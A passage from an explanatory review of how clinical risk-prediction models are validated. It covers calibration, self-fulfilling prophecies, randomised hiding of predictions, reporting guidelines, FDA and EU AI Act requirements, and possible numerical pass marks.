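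Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The patient then counts as having sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. They think the effect was small because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

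### A model that looks right while it does harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can lead to harmful decisions and still discriminate well afterwards. In a hypothetical example, a cancer clinic gives radiotherapy to everyone, and within two years 60 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die, compared with 30 of every 100 with slow-growing ones. A model trained on these records correctly predicts risks of 60% and 30%. The clinic decides that radiotherapy is futile for patients with a predicted risk above 50% and stops offering it to them. But fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy, and without it 80 of every 100 patients with these tumours die.

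Withholding radiotherapy has caused 20 deaths, and the model's AUROC has risen from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients it ranked as high-risk now die even more often. The calibration does show a change, since 80% died where the model predicted 60%. But the usual response, recalibrating the model to predict 80%, would make matters worse, because the model would then be perfectly calibrated and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger.

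Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for making decisions. If the same proportion of patients at each predicted risk have the outcome as before, acting on the predictions has not improved the results.

### What a trial would settle

A hospital could resolve both examples by calculating every patient's risk but hiding it from the doctors for a random selection of patients.

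| | Predicted risk | Event rate, prediction hidden | Event rate, prediction shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment that halves the risk | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Withheld radiotherapy | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Outcomes in patients whose predictions stay hidden show whether the model is calibrated, and in both cases it is. Comparing them with outcomes in patients whose predictions are shown reveals whether using the model helps or harms. A trial would need about 80 high-risk patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 40% to 20%, but about 2,300 in each to detect a fall from 40% to 36%.

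Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model, hiding its output may put patients at risk. That is a good argument for running the trial before the model becomes routine. Doctors may also apply what they learn from visible predictions to other patients. If so, randomising whole wards or hospitals would be better.

A silent period like the one at the Tufts hospitals is easier to arrange and measures calibration before the predictions can affect treatment. But it cannot show what doctors will do with the predictions, and its results go out of date as care changes. A hospital that already uses its model needs at least a record of who received which treatment, when, and why. Without that record, it cannot tell whether poor calibration is due to drift or to successful treatment prompted by the model.

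## What guidelines and regulators require, and what studies report

Hospitals and developers choose many of their own checks, but guidelines and a few laws influence the choice. A duty to report calibration does not set a standard that the model has to meet. A researcher who publishes a calibration slope of 0.4 has fulfilled that duty, even though the model's predicted risks are far too extreme.

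Several guidelines cover papers on clinical prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 34 questions for judging how well developers built a model and how far to trust its measured performance. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the guidance that uses ADNEX, compares 32 measures. It comes from STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods. *The MI-CLAIM checklist* is a one-page form for people writing clinical AI papers. The *ChAMAI checklist* (Cabitza and Campagner, 2021), also called the IJMEDI checklist, has 30 items and a points system.

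| Document | Purpose | Calibration | Response to inputs, or stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting | Authors "specify all measures and plots used", with calibration as an example | No item |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging quality and risk of bias | Reviewers judge whether researchers evaluated performance "appropriately", with calibration as an example | No question |
| STRATOS guidance | Choosing measures | A calibration plot is "essential to report" | Not among the four essentials |
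| MI-CLAIM | Reporting | Not named | Sensitivity analysis is "often appropriate"; authors discuss robustness to shifts in the data |
| ChAMAI | Reporting and scoring | Authors give a Brier score and a calibration plot | No item |

None of the five sets a numerical pass mark for calibration or stability.

### How far the guidelines go

A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI without measuring calibration. Under item 12e, authors should name the performance measures they used and explain why they chose them. Taken literally, this means a paper that used only the AUROC and explained why would comply. Collins and colleagues state that the guideline "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model" and is not a tool for appraising quality. The glossary does recommend a smoothed calibration curve drawn from individual patients' data. Under other items, authors who balanced their training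 data should describe any recalibration, and all authors should give confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. The item closest to input sensitivity is 27a, under which developers describe how users should handle poor-quality or missing inputs.

PROBAST+AI comes closer to setting a standard. It asks whether developers who balanced their data then recalibrated the model. A "no" counts against the quality of their work but does not automatically decide the overall rating. The tool's "risk of bias" rating, however, is about whether the reported performance is believable. If researchers test a model properly on thousands of new patients and find a calibration slope of 0.4, their evaluation can have a low risk of bias even though the model is badly calibrated. Moons and colleagues note that reviewers can be confident in the measured performance of a poorly developed model.

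Another PROBAST+AI question is whether researchers who used resampling repeated every step of model development. A bootstrap stability check also depends on this repetition. However, the question concerns estimates of the model's overall performance, so a "yes" does not mean that anyone checked how much an individual patient's predicted risk varied across resamples.

The *ChAMAI checklist* has 30 items and allots at most two points to calibration, so a paper could omit calibration and still get a high score. The checklist also calls for authors to report any data balancing, such as SMOTE, but does not mention recalibrating afterwards.

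*The MI-CLAIM checklist* is the only one of the five that mentions sensitivity analysis. A footnote lists it, without defining it, alongside the model's coefficients as a common way to examine a model for structured data. The form also requires authors to choose and justify a main performance measure, and gives the AUROC and the F-score as examples. The F1 score, the usual version of the F-score, was the only one of the 32 measures in the STRATOS guidance to fail both of the guidance's tests. It can give wrong probabilities a better score than correct ones, and it neither measures purely statistical performance nor properly weighs the consequences of errors. An author could complete the MI-CLAIM form with F1 as the main measure without examining calibration.

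### The position in law

The FDA regulates some clinical models as medical devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit. Under model development, the draft lists "an explanation of any calibration of the model output". The FDA seems to use "calibration" to mean an adjustment of the output, as Wojtusiak does, so a manufacturer that made no adjustment would have nothing to report under this item.

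Other parts of the draft could help expose miscalibration. The FDA generally wants test data to come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also wants results for subgroups, because good performance in some can hide poor performance in others.

The draft's recommendations are non-binding. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft was one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA has already finalised its guidance on changes that manufacturers plan in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). These changes could presumably include recalibrating a model after drift.

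Three FDA statisticians, Chen, Lu and Simonetti, go into more detail in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), which is not official guidance. They treat calibration and discrimination as two aspects of accuracy. They describe the calibration intercept, slope and plot as ways to evaluate a model that outputs a risk.

They also describe a precision study, which comes close to testing stability to input changes. Staff measure the same patient several times and compare the model's outputs. For example, if nurses take a patient's blood pressure and pulse three times within an hour and the model gives risks of 11%, 12% and 13%, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is about 8%. The study is inexpensive because nobody has to wait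 for the patient's outcome.

Chen and colleagues advise developers to improve a model if either figure is "too large", but set no limit. A single limit on the coefficient of variation would be hard to justify for a risk model, because a standard deviation of 1 percentage point gives a coefficient of variation of 50% for a patient with a 2% risk, but only 2% for a patient with a 50% risk.

American certification rules for health-record software rely on disclosure instead. A December 2023 rule required developers to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supplied, including measures of validity and fairness. The required information does not explicitly include calibration or global sensitivity analysis, so developers could choose their own measures. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed dropping these requirements.

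Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions must state the levels and measures of accuracy. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", and it too mentions neither calibration nor global sensitivity analysis. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027.

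It is less clear how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that models developed and used in academic medical centres need their own regulatory framework. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in general as "largely unregulated", and suggest that regulators and health professionals use PROBAST+AI to judge models before approving or buying them.

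### What researchers report

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues wrote in 2019 that systematic reviews had found that researchers assessed calibration far less often than discrimination. More recent reviews still find gaps.

*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a January 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many of the studies did not report details such as calibration and thresholds. The reviewers expected results from the newer version to be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". When a study does not report calibration, readers cannot tell whether its model is well calibrated.

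*In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome* is a 2025 review of models that predict death in hospital after a heart attack or unstable angina. Every included study did not fully report how the researchers built the model. The review rates calibration as at least as important as discrimination in clinical practice, but one of the checks it recommends is the outdated Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

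In reviews for the PROBAST update, Moons and colleagues also found that most studies of AI-based models were poorly conducted and reported. The reasons included inadequate assessment of performance, small samples, poor handling of missing data and failure to deal with overfitting.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a scoring system that should make it easier to compare fields and track progress. The score measures how completely researchers report their work, so a paper that fully describes a badly calibrated model could score higher than one that describes a good model vaguely.

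### A SHAP plot presented as global sensitivity analysis

Researchers also use the term "global sensitivity analysis" loosely. Yehuala, Baykemagn and Terefe (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms to predict feeding practices during diarrheal disease*, analysed survey data on 20,059 young children from 12 East African countries. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a child with diarrhoea received more food and drink than usual.

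One study reports using global sensitivity analysis to find the most influential attributes and to assess the model's "stability and robustness in the face of changes". The figure it presents is a SHAP plot, which ranks the attributes by importance and shows whether high values of each one raise or lower the prediction.

Calling the SHAP plot a sensitivity analysis is defensible, since Scholbeck and colleagues count SHAP as one and a plot covering many children describes the model as a whole. But the plot does not show how much a child's prediction would change if one attribute changed slightly, so it is not evidence of stability.

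Smoothness is also a strange thing to look for in this model, because the researchers had turned the continuous attributes into categories. For example, they grouped mothers' ages into 15–24, 25–34 and 35–49. A model that uses these groups gives the same prediction for mothers aged 25 and 34 if nothing else differs, but the prediction can jump at 35. A response curve would show the jump, while a SHAP plot of the categories would not show where it occurs on the age scale.

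Yehuala and colleagues also give the title "sensitivity analysis" to a table of results from a different kind of test, which they describe as temporal validation. They trained the models on surveys from 2020 or earlier and tested them on later ones. Each country contributed only one survey, so the test data came from Kenya, Madagascar, Mozambique and Tanzania, and the training data from the other eight countries. The test therefore covered new countries as well as a later period. The random forest's AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.97 in the main analysis. This is some of the paper's most useful evidence, but a reader looking for external validation could easily miss it under that title.

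Chen and colleagues use "sensitivity" and related words in all three senses described earlier. Besides diagnostic sensitivity, they describe models as "sensitive" to changes such as rotating an image, and their "sensitivity analysis" deals with images that a device rejects as too poor to read. Suppose a device detects 80 of 100 cancers, misses 10 and rejects the images of the other 10. Its sensitivity is 89% if the analyst excludes the rejected images, but 80% if the analyst counts them as misses. This worst-case calculation is a sensitivity analysis in the clinical-trial sense and does not change the model's inputs.

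### The case for mandatory checks

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in the editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, want leading journals to require, as a condition of publication, that authors validate their models on large independent datasets, analyse robustness across different clinical settings, and report calibration and uncertainty. They argue that thousands of models have been published but very few have measurably improved care, so journals should stop rewarding publication for its own sake.

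The case for a requirement is strongest for calibration. An analyst who has calculated an AUROC already has the predictions and outcomes needed to draw a calibration curve. If a paper omits the curve, a hospital considering the model cannot tell from the paper whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Journals could also require the curve without waiting for a new law.

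Cabitza and colleagues want researchers to examine calibration both overall and around the decision thresholds that doctors use, where errors are most likely to affect treatment. They are less convincing when they call calibration "a more robust and transportable property" than measures that depend on how common a disease is. EuroSCORE's calibration deteriorated over a decade even though its AUROC held up, which is a good reason to require repeated checks.

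Their robustness requirement, that a model keep its performance when the data vary, would not necessarily cover responsiveness. A model could perform consistently across ten hospitals and still predict a lower risk when a patient's vital signs become critical, as the logistic regression tested by Pias and colleagues did. This could happen if such patients were too rare to affect the model's overall performance. A journal that wanted to catch this fault would also have to require tests on altered records.

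### Compliance without understanding

Requiring a check does not ensure that researchers understand it. *Interpretable machine learning analysis of the impact of tranexamic acid*, a 2026 paper on kidney function after hip replacement, states that the study followed TRIPOD+AI and includes a box labelled as the checklist. The box instead contains the guideline's glossary, with "Yes" written beside the definitions of terms such as calibration and class imbalance, so it does not show whether the study complied with the guideline or whether the model was calibrated.

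The East African study by Yehuala and colleagues includes a calibration plot for the random forest, but the text explains only what such plots are for and gives no result. They also used SMOTE to increase the number of training examples with the outcome from 1,765 to 14,282, and mention no recalibration. Without it, the oversampling would multiply the predicted odds by about eight in a logistic regression, one of their four models.

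The study also reports confidence intervals, as TRIPOD+AI recommends. But the 95% interval given for the random forest's accuracy runs from 92.5% to 97.2%, so it does not contain the reported accuracy of 97.86%, as it should. An editor who checked only whether the paper included a confidence interval would miss this error.

These examples support better reviewing more than they support fewer requirements. The mistakes in the East African paper are visible only because it reported so much. But if a journal adds requirements without finding reviewers who can judge the results, it may receive more plots without the models improving.

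### What the checks would cost

Drawing a calibration curve takes little work, but recruiting enough patients to make it informative can be expensive. In the covid-19 example, estimating the slope precisely took nearly three times as many patients as estimating the AUROC. If an outcome affects 1% of patients, a study needs about 20,000 patients to observe 200 events. A strict requirement for large validation studies could therefore keep models for rare diseases out of leading journals, even if those models were better than anything else available. A journal could instead accept a small study with wide confidence intervals, provided its conclusions were tentative.

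Sensitivity analysis mostly takes people's time. A trained model can usually produce thousands of predictions in minutes, but clinicians have to decide which changes to a record are realistic and whether each change should raise or lower the predicted risk. Retraining can also take a lot of computing time. If a neural network takes ten hours to train, 200 bootstrap versions take 2,000 hours. A hospital buying a commercial model could not retrain it this way unless the manufacturer shared the training data and code.

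### Whether to set a pass mark

A numerical standard would prevent developers from reporting poor calibration and calling it good, but the obvious rules work badly.

Suppose a regulator required a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. In a study like the covid-19 example, with 949 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would fall outside this range by chance about 19% of the time. The regulator could instead require that the confidence interval for the slope include 1, but then poorly calibrated models would pass more easily in small studies. If a study was so small that the interval extended 0.6 on either side of the estimate, a model with a true slope of 0.7 would pass more than 80% of the time.

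A model that gave every patient the average risk would satisfy a limit on the ECE. ADNEX would have failed a limit on the O:E ratio, such as 0.9 to 1.1, even though using it was better than giving every woman the same surgery.

Individual researchers have proposed limits for other checks, such as Bellibatlu's limit on flipped decisions and Eniolade's limit on differences in ECE between subgroups, but these limits have the weaknesses described earlier.

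A more promising approach is to set a separate standard for each model and its intended use. Chen and colleagues describe studies in which researchers fix a performance goal in advance and compare it with one end of a confidence interval. For a risk model, the goal could be based on the decision threshold. A regulator might require the 95% confidence interval for the event rate to lie entirely below the threshold among unflagged patients and entirely above it among flagged patients.

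ADNEX would just meet this standard at a threshold of 10%. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer (6.3%, interval 4.1% to 9.6%). Of the women it flagged, 72% had cancer. If the study had included half as many women in the same proportions, the upper end of the interval for unflagged women would have been 11.3%, and the model would have failed. Developers would therefore have a reason to run larger studies.

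This standard would still allow large errors in predicted risk away from the threshold, which matters to a patient who wants to know her own risk. It also requires clinicians to agree on the threshold, which they did not in the ADNEX case.
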